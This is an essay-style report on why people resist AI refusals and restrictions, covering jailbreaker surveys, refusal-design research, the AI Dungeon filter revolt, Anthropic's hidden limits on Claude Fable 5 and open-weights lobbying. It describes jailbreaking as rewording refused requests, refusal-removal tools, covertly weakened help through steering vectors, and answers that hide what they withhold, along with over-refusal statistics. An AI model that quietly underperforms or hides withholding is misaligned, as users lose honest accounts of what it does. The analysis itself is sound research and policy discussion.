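Advocates and famous jailbreakers are a small part of the resistance. Hacker ideals are much less prominent in three studies of larger groups.

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. They first approached the people sharing the most jailbreaks online, then asked each to suggest others. The participants included professors, programmers, an artist and someone who did inventory at a weed farm.

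Most participants attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. "Does it need a purpose?" one asked. Many also worried about harm, and some hoped for a job or an audience. The researchers' final analysis does not list freedom of information as a motive, and "censorship" was one of the labels they left uncategorized. When asked what they called the activity, six participants said prompt engineering, three said hacking, two said jailbreaking, and others said alchemy or spellcasting.

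One participant's motive was almost the opposite of Barlow's. He jailbroke models to show that OpenAI could not control them, because he feared that more powerful ones might kill everyone. People can therefore use jailbreaks to argue for more control over AI as easily as for less.

The study is a good record of the early days, but Inie and colleagues deliberately did not count how many people held each view, and they spoke only to people who shared their results openly. Few of those participants had long experience of being refused at that point.

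*Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) examined r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines. The researchers collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025. They used software to group the posts by topic, then chose heavily discussed posts on relevant topics to read closely. The paper gives two different sizes for this sample, 134 posts with 2,270 comments and 124 posts with 14,813 comments. One researcher did all the qualitative coding.

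Some members of the forum plainly come from the free software movement. Lee and colleagues call them "purists", because they argue over what "open source" means for a model much as programmers once argued over licences. Some purists say a model isn't open unless anyone can rebuild it from published code and data. The "pragmatists" care more about what a release lets them do. They were grateful to Meta for releasing its weights, and argued that the company owed them nothing.

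Members gave many reasons for using open models, including privacy, lower costs, and software that didn't change overnight when a company updated it. They also complained of "paternalistic" filters, and one compared a model limited for safety to "a dull knife that can't cut". Some saw releasing weights as a way to make later regulation pointless. Zimmermann had the same plan for PGP, but that doesn't show they got the idea from him. The study doesn't establish which reason was most common, and choosing heavily discussed posts probably favours subjects that people like to argue about.

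Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed more ordinary users in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*. In June and July 2024 they screened 3,270 UK adults, chosen to represent the population by age, gender and ethnicity, and kept 906 who used chatbots at least once a week. Of these, 351 said a chatbot had refused a task, and 231 had tried to get the refused answer anyway. Grosse and Ebert count any such attempt as jailbreaking, even asking again in different words.

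The reasons were almost equally common. People could choose more than one:

- To explore the chatbot's abilities and limits: 129
- For entertainment: 121
- To get specific information: 120

The questionnaire did not list opposition to censorship as a reason for trying to get past a refusal, so it can't show how many people had that motive. Only two people wrote in their own reasons. One wanted a gory scene for a book, and the other said the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request. About two thirds of the people who met a refusal tried to get past it, which is far too many for most of them to be hackers. Self-rated technical skill did not predict who tried.

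### Other explanations

Irritation at over-refusal is the simplest explanation for many of these users' resistance. The person with the gory scene needn't have any view about information in general. Irritation also explains why somebody might complain bitterly about one answer and forget it when the next one arrives. If irritation is the main cause, more accurate refusals should calm most critics, though they would not satisfy Weidmann, who objects to a few companies making the decision at all.

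Some of the demand for models that don't refuse comes from people who want sexual or companion role-play, which hacker texts hardly mention. Members of r/LocalLLaMA defended erotic role-play as a safer alternative to pornography, and people on X described using altered models to make pornography, according to Michigan Public. Users revolted over limits on role-play before most people had heard of jailbreaking a chatbot. In 2021 players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game built on an OpenAI model, protested when its maker began filtering sexual content involving minors and the filter also caught innocent stories. Some of them left for a new service, NovelAI. In February 2023 the companion app Replika stopped its characters from doing erotic role-play, and users said they felt they had lost a partner, a grief that has little to do with freedom of information. The company restored the feature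 for existing customers a month later.

Partisan anger explains why some people object to particular refusals and companies. Someone angry that a chatbot won't praise Trump may not mind if it won't praise Biden. EFF notes that the government attacked Anthropic as a "woke" company after Anthropic resisted the Pentagon's demands. Someone who mistrusts authority in general should dislike both the lab's rules and the White House's, but a partisan can side with one against the other. None of the three studies recorded participants' party politics, so it is hard to say how common partisan objections are.

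People run models at home for privacy, even when a hosted model would answer them. One forum member used a local model in therapy work to protect patients. The Human Rights Foundation's *AI and Individual Rights Newsletter* objects to OpenAI requiring government identification from developers who want its latest models, and says that some have also had to scan their faces. This motive overlaps with hacker culture, since privacy was central to the cypherpunks. But therapists have a professional duty of confidentiality, so they have reason to protect privacy whether or not they share the views in Hughes's manifesto.

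Cost matters to people who may never encounter a refusal. One member of r/LocalLLaMA calculated that processing a very large batch of text at home took $20 of electricity, compared with $400 through the cheapest hosted service. Another found that an Apple computer would have to run at full capacity for six years before it became cheaper than using OpenAI's models. Savings therefore explain why some heavy users choose open models, but others who stay with them must have different reasons.

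Commercial interest explains much of the money and lobbying. A company may give a model away because free models increase demand for something else it sells, such as chips or computing time. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) calls this "the familiar strategy of commoditizing a complement" and sees it as ordinary competition. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI runs on, has agreed to buy Hugging Face. Members of r/LocalLLaMA understood these motives and mostly didn't mind them. Some sold customized models themselves.

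Rivalry with China has won open models support from people with little interest in hacker ideals. Neither Levy's tenets nor Stallman's freedoms mention national advantage. Andreessen Horowitz's *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* starts from China's lead in open models and asks US policymakers to protect American ones from "undue restraints". Other countries worry about depending on the United States. The day after the export-control order of June 2026, the Chinese lab Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and promoted it as a model without borders, according to Lawfare. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model of its own. Both models must have been in preparation well before the order, but it gave their developers a ready argument for releasing them.

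Hacker culture therefore accounts well for the resistance from EFF, Coin Center, the security veterans and free software programmers like Weidmann. It explains Pliny's arguments better than Pliny's original motive. It explains little of the resistance from role-players, partisans, people saving money, or firms that gain from open models. Ordinary users probably far outnumber people in the cypherpunk tradition, but that tradition supplies many of the arguments, and a user annoyed by a refusal can quickly find a complete theory of why it is wrong. According to an earlier Lawfare article, *Bernstein* has kept a strong hold on Silicon Valley's imagination, helped by *Crypto*, Levy's book about the encryption disputes.

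### The critique of cyberlibertarianism

Some critics distrust the hacker tradition itself. In *The Californian Ideology* (1995), the British media theorists Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron argued that Silicon Valley had combined the free spirit of the hippies with the ambition of young entrepreneurs, which let people who believed technology would free everyone agree with people who wanted low taxes and weak government. They pointed out that these people ignored how much public money had gone into computers and the internet, and how many poorly paid workers the industry depended on.

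David Golumbia, an American scholar of digital culture, argued in *Cyberlibertarianism*, published in 2024 after his death, that talk of digital freedom teaches people to see democratic regulation as a threat, and that this mainly benefits large companies and the political right. He thought people could spread this view without considering themselves libertarians or right-wing. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) was one of the main organizations he criticized.

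There is good evidence for part of this. Andreessen Horowitz, which backed Hartford, lobbies for open models in which it has a financial interest. Publishing weights freely also leaves much of the power with the few organizations that can afford to build the next model. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, made a similar case with two colleagues in *Nature* in 2024. She returned to the subject in *Open Source* (Whittaker, 2026), in a series that challenges the dominant ways of talking about AI. Whittaker is very close to the cypherpunk cause, and her example shows that people can defend strong encryption without accepting the industry's account of openness.

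Defenders of the tradition reply that it has protected people against companies as well as governments. EFF opposed the film studios over DeCSS and Apple over the iPhone. After Barlow died in 2018, Cohn wrote that critics had wrongly made him a symbol of naive optimism. She said he knew technology could empower evil and chose to work on the good it could do. On this view, EFF is concerned in 2026 with activists and ordinary users who need AI tools, and Anthropic's interests happened to coincide with theirs.

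That reply is persuasive about EFF, whose positions have been fairly consistent regardless of who gained from them, but less so about investors who took up the cause when they had something to sell. Still, showing that a company benefits from an argument does not refute it. Netscape would have profited from looser encryption rules, but those rules would also have made its foreign users safer.

Golumbia's critique fits people who oppose AI laws better than people who object to refusals. Opposing any regulation of open weights may well help private power, as he feared, but people who object to a refusal are usually objecting to a rule that a private company wrote. The critique does apply to them if they also want to keep elected governments from regulating AI, because the largest companies would then face fewer limits of any kind.

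### Hackers who want limits

A hacker background doesn't determine what a person thinks about AI safety. Schneier, whose textbook helped expose the absurdity of the encryption rules, called for government regulation of internet-connected devices in *Click Here to Kill Everybody* (2018). He argued that insecure software could now cause physical harm and that the market would not fix the problem. Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research provided the scientific basis for tools like Heretic, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn" about models with their refusals removed.

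Connor Leahy has held both positions. In 2019, as a student in Munich, he set out to rebuild GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had partly withheld for fear of misuse, and announced that he would publish his version. After talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere, he decided not to, and explained why in his essay *The Hacker Learns to Trust*. He still doubted that this model was very dangerous, but thought researchers should make caution a habit before someone built one that was. A year later he helped found EleutherAI, a volunteer group that published large models for anyone to download, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 3*. He has since campaigned for strict legal limits on the most powerful AI.

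## What refusals do to user trust and lab legitimacy

Even a programmer who wants strict limits on AI may object to how a particular lab imposes them. The objection can be about trust, which is whether the model and its maker are honest, competent and on the user's side, or about legitimacy, which is whether the lab has the right to make the rule, even if the user dislikes it. A driver can accept a council's right to set a speed limit they think is too low, yet distrust a speed camera that misreads number plates. Researchers have studied trust, or things close to it, far more than legitimacy.

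### How people rate a refusal

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people in the United States to rate eight chatbot exchanges each. Every exchange began with a question that sounds harmless, such as how to make a fire without matches. The researchers gave each participant a motive for asking. In half the exchanges it was innocent, such as preparing for a camping trip, and in half it was malicious, such as planning to burn evidence. The participant then saw one of five kinds of response, which GPT-4o had written in advance:

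- Full compliance answers the question.
- Partial compliance gives general information and stays deliberately vague, without admitting that anything is missing.
- An explained refusal declines and gives a reason.
- A redirection declines and offers something related.
- A direct refusal just declines.

Participants rated each response on scales from 1 to 7. These are the average ratings implied by the study's regression.

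| Response | Satisfaction | Willingness to keep using the chatbot | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.52 | 5.49 | 5.35 | 2.30 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 4.28 | 4.41 | 3.41 |
| Explained refusal | 2.84 | 3.30 | 4.25 | 4.61 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 3.24 | 3.58 | 4.57 |
| Direct refusal | 2.07 | 2.51 | 2.72 | 5.15 |

A direct refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.45 points compared with a full answer, while partial compliance lowered it by 1.41. Adding an explanation to a refusal raised satisfaction by less than a point, but raised transparency by about a point and a half.

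Participants' motives made almost no difference to their ratings overall. If anything, those with a malicious motive reacted worse to a refusal than those with an innocent one. Such ratings can therefore help a lab decide how to refuse, but not which requests to refuse, because people also rate a chatbot highly when it helps them do harm.

The oddest result is that participants rated partial compliance as slightly more transparent than an explained refusal, although it is the only one of the four that hides the fact that the chatbot is holding back. Participants presumably didn't notice. Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance to designers, and found that the nine models they tested seldom used it. But a high transparency rating is a poor basis for trust if it depends on users not noticing, because they may find out later.

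The study didn't measure trust directly. Its closest measure was participants' stated willingness to keep using the chatbot, not their actual use. Participants were also role-playing, so a refusal had no real consequences for them. They rated direct refusals as much less ethically appropriate than full answers, but those ratings judged single responses and don't show whether participants thought the company had the right to decide.

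### How often a model declines, and whether it says why

Most people use a chatbot repeatedly and occasionally encounter refusals. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of refusal frequency. Each of their 599 participants rated 18 responses to general questions about health, law, finance and other subjects. Some answers were correct and others contained invented facts. One group saw no refusals, and the others saw a few or many, with or without an explanation.

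These refusals were about uncertainty, not safety. The system said it was unable to answer, and the explanation, if there was one, was that it had found too little information or conflicting information. The main results were:

- People were most satisfied with correct answers, then with invented ones, and least with refusals, even though they rated the invented answers as less accurate than the correct ones.
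- An explanation made a refusal more satisfying when refusals were rare, but not when they were frequent.
- Even with explanations, people who saw a few refusals were slightly less satisfied on average than people who saw none.
- A system that sometimes refused got no credit for caution. People did not rate its other answers as more accurate than those of a system that always answered.

The first result should concern any lab that trains its models on user ratings, since people preferred a doubtful answer to an admission of ignorance. The second suggests that better explanations won't make up for too many refusals.

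It is uncertain how far this applies to safety refusals. Unlike "I couldn't find enough information", which describes the system, "that would be harmful" is partly a comment on the person asking. Li and colleagues found that models do little to soften these refusals beyond suggesting safer alternatives. They think this may leave people feeling ashamed or provoked, though they did not test it on users. Telling people their request would be harmful could easily do less for trust than admitting uncertainty, or even damage it.

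### Safe completions

In August 2025, OpenAI changed how its models refuse requests. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that the company had trained earlier models to either answer a request fully or refuse it outright. The model had to guess the user's intent, and small changes of wording could alter the guess. In their example, OpenAI's o3 model received two requests for the same details of an electrical circuit for igniting fireworks material. It fully answered the one that read like an engineering problem and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious.

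With safe completions, the training judges what the model writes rather than what the user seems to want. The model chooses between three kinds of response:

1. It answers directly if the request is harmless.
2. It gives general guidance, without working instructions, if the subject is restricted but not forbidden.
3. It declines, briefly says why and suggests an alternative if it can't safely help even in part.

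During training, one scoring model rates how safe a response is, *s*, and another rates how helpful it is, *h*. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that full instructions for the circuit score 0.9 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal, which the old method would have counted as a success, scores 1 for safety but perhaps 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1. A response that withholds the figures but directs the user to the safety standards and the manufacturer's data might score 1 for safety and 0.6 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to be as useful as it can without breaking the rules.

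OpenAI also rewrote the rule on wrongdoing, which used to cover any request that resembled a search for advice or instructions. The test is now whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, the model can give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not a guide. It should still refuse if somebody states an intention to hurt people, even if the information is general.

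The researchers compared the two methods on about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT use. In one comparison between models that differed only in their safety training, the model trained on safe completions was safer on dual-use requests, about as safe on harmless and malicious ones, and more helpful when its answers were safe. Its mistakes were also less serious. OpenAI ran these tests itself and measured helpfulness, not trust, but the approach deals directly with the flat refusals that people dislike most. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes another approach to the same problem, which leaves the decision to refuse unchanged and makes the refusal more explanatory and constructive.

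Safe completions may or may not disclose that information is being withheld. In OpenAI's fireworks example, GPT-5 openly declines to give the figures, then offers what it can. But the definition of the second kind of response doesn't require the model to disclose that it is leaving anything out. A general answer without that disclosure is very close to Zheng's partial compliance, and a user may take it for the best the model can do. The design also doesn't affect legitimacy, because OpenAI still decides what to restrict, and a hacker who objects to that has the same objection to a politer refusal.

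### AI Dungeon

The 2021 revolt of AI Dungeon's players is an early example of a company losing its users' trust over a rule that few people disputed. OpenAI, whose GPT-3 model wrote most of the game's text, had found that some players were generating sexual scenes involving children, and it told Latitude, the game's developer, to act. In April, Latitude began testing a filter without announcing it.

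Players discovered the filter when it interrupted their games. Even a phrase such as "eight-year-old laptop" could set it off. They also learned that Latitude's staff might read private stories the filter flagged. Many had used the game to write things they would never have shown anyone. Players cancelled subscriptions and posted hostile reviews, and some moved to NovelAI, which promised privacy and no filter.

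Hardly anyone defended the scenes that Latitude was trying to stop. Players were mostly angry about the filter's mistakes, the lack of warning and having their private stories read. Latitude could have avoided much of this anger by announcing the filter beforehand and telling players who would see their text.

The move to NovelAI suggests that refusals can drive people to less restricted models, but no study appears to have measured how often this happens. AI Dungeon's filter and its loss of privacy happened at the same time, so either could have caused the move. The growing number of uncensored models on Hugging Face has other causes too, so it doesn't show how often refusals drive people away. Grosse and Ebert's British survey didn't track whether people who had met a refusal later changed services.

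A lab could test whether stricter filters drive users away by giving one to a random group and counting how many left. To learn where they went, someone would have to follow the same people for months across hosted and local models. No study seems to have asked users directly whether they accept a lab's right to set its rules. None seems to have compared their reactions to open and hidden limits either, and the best available evidence on hidden limits is a public dispute.

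### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with strict limits on hacking and biology. Users could see when these limits applied because they got a notice whenever Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. But on page 13 of the system card, a 319-page document about the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 would also give weaker help with "frontier LLM development" without telling the user. This included building the systems that train the most advanced language models and designing AI chips.

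Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, preserved the original passage, which Anthropic has since replaced. It lists three possible methods:

- Prompt modification changes the user's request before the model reads it.
- Steering vectors alter the numbers inside the model as it runs, to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning adds a small set of trained parameters that change how the model behaves.

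Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, or 300 requests in every million, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) still gives the original reason for the technical limit. The company feared speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards, though it was unsure how serious that risk was. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, but a technical limit would also stop people willing to break those terms.

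AI researchers found the passage within hours. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the critics included people who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it greatly strengthened the argument that labs use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, imagined Claude turning "a bit dumb" while helping with AI research on Alzheimer's disease. That was probably an exaggeration, since Anthropic had aimed the limit at a narrow kind of work, but researchers had no way to check. Some developers were already suspicious because Anthropic had quietly changed its programming tool, Claude Code, earlier in the year in ways they thought had made it worse.

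According to Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic changed the policy late on Wednesday, apologized, and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It would now visibly send requests about frontier development to Opus 4.8, as it already did with requests about hacking and biology. For developers who connect their own software to the model, it would block these requests and state the reason, unless the developers had chosen to have a weaker model answer.

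Anthropic kept the limit. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company now also cited national security. For example, it did not want Claude to help foreign adversaries improve their AI chips. Willison welcomed the notices but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusal altogether. The notices had barely begun when the government's export-control order took Fable 5 offline on June 12.

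### Why a lab might hide a limit

Anthropic gave a practical reason for the secrecy. If a limit is visible, someone who wants help with a forbidden project can keep rewording the request until the notice stops appearing. The filter therefore has to withstand a lot of probing, and building one that can takes time. If the limit is hidden, a rival can't easily tell a blocked request from an ordinary mediocre answer. Anthropic said hiding the limit allowed it to target the restriction narrowly, release the model sooner and affect very few innocent users.

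After the reversal, an Anthropic spokesperson warned that users might see more false alarms while the company improved the new filters. People who had demanded openness could therefore expect more over-refusal, at least for a while.

However, this explanation leaves out a drawback of secrecy. Users who don't know about a limit can't report that it has caught them by mistake, so Anthropic would have lost its best source of information about its errors. Nobody outside the company could have checked the claim that there were few errors.

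Banks face a similar problem with card fraud. They usually tell a customer that a payment was declined, but not exactly what made it look suspicious, because thieves would use that information. Anthropic could likewise tell users when a filter has been applied while keeping its workings secret. A determined person could still use those notices to probe the filter, but the lab can close the account.

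### Why hidden limits anger hackers more

An open refusal frustrates hackers, but they know they have been refused. The students at MIT could see the rope around IBM's machine and used the TX-0 instead. A programmer whom Claude openly refuses can try another model or argue with the rule. Gilmore's claim that the Net routes around censorship also depends on somebody noticing the censorship. If a Usenet site had subtly altered an article instead of dropping it, readers might never have looked for another copy.

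Hidden limits also interfere with hands-on learning. A programmer changes something, runs the program and draws a conclusion from the result. If the assistant deliberately gives weak advice, the conclusion will be wrong, and the programmer may spend days looking for a fault in sound work. The limit would have affected only 0.03% of requests, but everyone working near the restricted subject would have had reason to suspect a disappointing answer. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that critics also worried about academic tests of the model. A researcher measuring how well Fable 5 could help build AI might have measured the weakened version without knowing it.

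Programmers have a particular fear of tools that deceive them. In 1984, the year Levy's book appeared, Unix co-creator Ken Thompson gave a lecture about rigging a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run. His compiler could secretly add a back door to other programs and pass the trick on to new versions of itself. Nobody would find it by reading the source code. When reissbaker posted *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* to the programmers' forum Lobsters, one reader imagined a compiler that refused to compile a competing language properly, and another suggested one that rejected the work of rival compiler developers. A third concluded that people would come to prefer local models they control.

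Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, distinguished visible limits from hidden ones in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. He found the visible filters on hacking and biology frustrating, but thought Anthropic was within its rights and consistent in using them. He called a model that becomes less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned AI", and said he could no longer trust the best model in the world for his own work. He used the episode to argue for open models that people can inspect and change. His reaction suggests that a lab can keep a critic's respect by disclosing its refusal policy, even if the critic would prefer no policy.

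### What makes a refusal rule legitimate

People often accept rules they dislike if they think the process is fair. In the 1980s the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed more than 1,500 people in Chicago about the law. He found that their sense of whether the authorities acted fairly mattered more to their obedience than the fear of punishment. A lab has less power than a court, and its customers can leave, so it owes them less. But a rule that all the leading labs adopt is hard to escape. It is reasonable to ask at least five things of such a rule:

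- Publicity: users can find out what the rule is and when the lab is applying it to them.
- Reasons: the lab explains the rule, and the explanation fits what the rule covers.
- Appeal: a user can challenge a mistake and get an answer.
- Even application: the lab treats similar people alike, including itself.
- No self-dealing: the lab doesn't use a rule that it presents as protecting the public to benefit itself.

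The table applies them to both versions of the limit on frontier development.

| Test | Hidden version, June 9 | Visible version, June 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | In the system card, but no notice to the user | A notice every time |
| Reasons | The danger of helping less careful rivals | The same, plus national security |
| Appeal | Impossible for users who don't know | Possible, but the announcement offered no procedure |
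| Even application | Binds customers, not Anthropic | Unchanged |
| No self-dealing | Slows Anthropic's competitors | Unchanged |

Anthropic was more open about the policy than the word "secret" suggests. It disclosed the policy in the system card on the day of release, which is how critics learned of it. A company that wanted to deceive everyone would have left it out. But few people read page 13 of a system card before asking a question, and those who did still couldn't tell whether the limit had affected the answer they got. Anthropic fixed this by switching to notices.

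The reasons are harder to accept because each implies a different rule. If the danger is that AI advances too quickly, the rule should also restrain Anthropic, which has one of the fastest research programmes. If the danger is foreign adversaries, the rule should depend on who is asking, and an American university should be exempt. If Anthropic doesn't want to help its competitors, the rule makes sense as it stands, but it isn't mainly a safety rule. In one heading of its revised card, Anthropic calls the original limits "competitive use safeguards", which fits the last explanation best.

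Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, criticized Anthropic for applying the rule unevenly, since it would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering others who tried. He proposed that the lab with the top model should not use it to develop AI, while everyone else could, and argued that the frontier would then by definition stop advancing. That doesn't follow, because a rival could use the model to catch up and then overtake its maker. His complaint is still fair. A safety rule that exempts the company with the most powerful model needs a very good justification, and Anthropic can't be the only judge of whether it is more careful than others.

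The best defence is that companies don't have to help their competitors. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, argued in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic had "fully legitimate reasons" for keeping others from building frontier models with Fable 5, even if the motive was partly commercial. He considered the secrecy a serious mistake, but one that Anthropic had fixed within 48 hours. Anthropic also said that bans on building competing systems were standard in the industry. The visible limit is therefore an ordinary term of business, and customers who dislike it can buy from another company.

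But Anthropic also presented the limit as a safety measure. A lab asks the public to accept its refusals on weapons on the grounds that it understands the danger and gains little from refusing. Each time it gives the same justification for a rule that protects its business, people have more reason to doubt its other refusals. This is the serious part of Ball's complaint, and it would have applied even if the limit had been visible from the start. Anthropic's position would have been easier to defend if it had described the limit as mainly commercial.

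Its limits on biology pass more of the tests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* names the subjects that still go to a weaker model, including virology and toxicology, and explains the danger. The company admits that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology or drug development, so it is giving up business. At first these filters were also far too sensitive. The day after the launch, Understanding AI's reporter triggered one by asking "What is protein?" By September, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, vetted life scientists could apply for a version with looser limits. This gives many of the people hindered by the rule a way past it, though it is not quite an appeal.

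Notices don't resolve a lab's conflict of interest. Company law partly addresses such conflicts by having directors who stand to gain from a decision disclose their interest and let people without one decide. A lab could similarly ask outside experts to define which help with AI development is dangerous, and to say whether the lab's own research should follow the same rule. Lambert made a related point when he wrote that Anthropic should not build these safeguards alone. The experts would need to see confidential research, and rivals might try to influence them. But a limit that independent experts had approved would be much harder to dismiss as a way to hold back competitors.

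## What the resistance has changed in law and industry policy

Opponents of restrictions have put much of their effort into politics because a law binds every lab and takes far longer to undo than a lab's own rules. Anthropic, for example, dropped the hidden limits in Fable 5 in two days. In politics, these opponents mostly defend open weights, because people refused by hosted models can usually turn to an open one. Programmers and academics once made most of the arguments for openness, but by July 2026 Nvidia and Microsoft were leading the campaign.

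### California's SB 1047

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them if their carelessness led to a catastrophe.

Open-source developers pointed out that nobody can shut down a model that strangers have downloaded. They also feared being held liable for whatever a modified copy did. Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI sent Wiener joint comments, while Meta and Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the bill. Legislators then narrowed both rules so that developers would have had to shut down only the copies they controlled, and anyone who spent at least $10 million retraining a model would have become responsible for the new version.

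Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September anyway, saying it regulated models by size and could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law, also by Wiener, that makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the law's first year, argues that how California carries it out will affect AI policy well beyond the state.

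### Kimi K3 and the July letter

The next big dispute began on July 16, 2026, when Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the model was within one generation of the best American ones by independent measures. Moonshot published its weights on July 27.

In the days between, reporters learned that parts of the Trump administration wanted to restrict Chinese models in the United States. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also threatened sanctions against foreign labs that "steal" from American ones, by which he meant distillation. Officials suspected Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Claude Fable 5, but the dates make that doubtful, since Fable 5 came out only in June and was offline for part of that month.

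On July 24 a group of companies replied with a three-page letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation, asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to give startups and researchers more access to computing power. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted the letter in his first post on X. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* points out that the text never directly mentions China, although it appeared four days after the reports of a ban.

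The first list of signatories did not include OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By August 3, Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories on its copy of the letter, including Amazon, SpaceX, EleutherAI, Nous Research, Ollama and Venice, a chatbot service that advertises uncensored models.

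OpenAI's signature was a surprise. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, had just warned of "full AI communism". He also called open weights "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in leading models, as Truth on the Market recounts. Ball may not have been speaking for the company, but two days before the letter appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described both labs as opposing open models.

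### What the signatories took from free software

Most of the letter's claims have a recognizable ancestor.

| Older argument | The companies' version |
|---|---|
| Users should be free to study, change and share a program | Organizations can inspect and adapt a model, and need not depend on one supplier |
| Secrecy hides flaws from people who could fix them | Transparency "can be more secure than obscurity" |
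| Limits on encryption disarm honest users | Defenders need models as capable as the attackers' |
| Programmers should build on one another's work | Distillation continues a long tradition of improving existing technology |
| Nobody can recall a program once it is out | Nobody can recall published weights, and this is a real risk |

Zimmermann released PGP early because nobody would be able to recall it once it was out. Open weights can't be recalled either, and the companies list this among their dangers, arguing only that a ban is the wrong response.

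The companies also simplify the history by crediting the work of the 1980s to "early open-source software pioneers". The term "open source" dates from 1998, and people adopted it partly because Stallman's talk of freedom put businesses off. Stallman wanted to free users from the owners of software, whereas the companies write about customers, competition and American leadership. They never mention free speech, censorship or refusals.

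Open weights also don't meet the standard that the companies invoke. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) compares them with the four software freedoms and ranks them below open source. Under the organization's definition of open-source AI, a developer must also publish the training code and describe the training data in detail. Most of the models that the letter would protect don't meet that definition.

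The comparison with software security only partly holds. People find flaws in open-source programs partly by reading the code, but nobody can read weights, so outsiders have to test the model or study its internals with special tools. They have still found a good deal this way, such as the leftover censorship in R1 1776. Repairs are a bigger problem, because they only work if people install them. Linux users install a fix because the flaw endangers them, but an attacker whose model will help with an attack keeps the old version.

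### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic did not sign. On July 27 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a post on Anthropic's website answering accusations that the company wanted open weights banned to protect its business. He starts from two fears. The first is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build stronger AI than the United States and use it for permanent military superiority or deeper repression. The second is that somebody will use a powerful model for a cyberattack or a biological attack, or that the model itself will have serious alignment problems. His argument then runs roughly like this:

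1. Banning American companies from using Chinese open models addresses neither fear. China's army can have its own models whether or not anyone publishes the weights, and attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.
2. Stronger models need more chips, and China cannot make enough advanced ones. The United States should therefore stop selling it powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and crack down on smuggling.
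3. Distillation gives Chinese labs better models than their chips would otherwise allow, so the government should deter labs from doing it on an industrial scale.
4. Open weights may be riskier than closed models, because guardrails are hard to apply, nobody can monitor use, and nobody can withdraw the weights. Testing should show whether they are.
5. Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should therefore go through mandatory safety tests before release. Less capable models should be exempt.

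The first step is sound, and it aligns Anthropic with the companies on the measure they feared most. The second and third steps are more about the balance of power with China than about the openness of any model, as Amodei says.

The last step is the one that matters for open weights, and it leaves out what happens to a model that fails. If a closed model and an open one have the same dangerous skill, the closed one might pass because filters and monitoring contain the skill, while the open one might fail because anyone can remove its refusals. If models that fail can't be released, mandatory testing would keep the most capable open models off the market even without a ban on open weights. Amodei hopes that better methods will prevent this, and mentions research on training models in a modular way. Until such methods work, supporters of open weights have good reason to ask how strict the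 tests would be.

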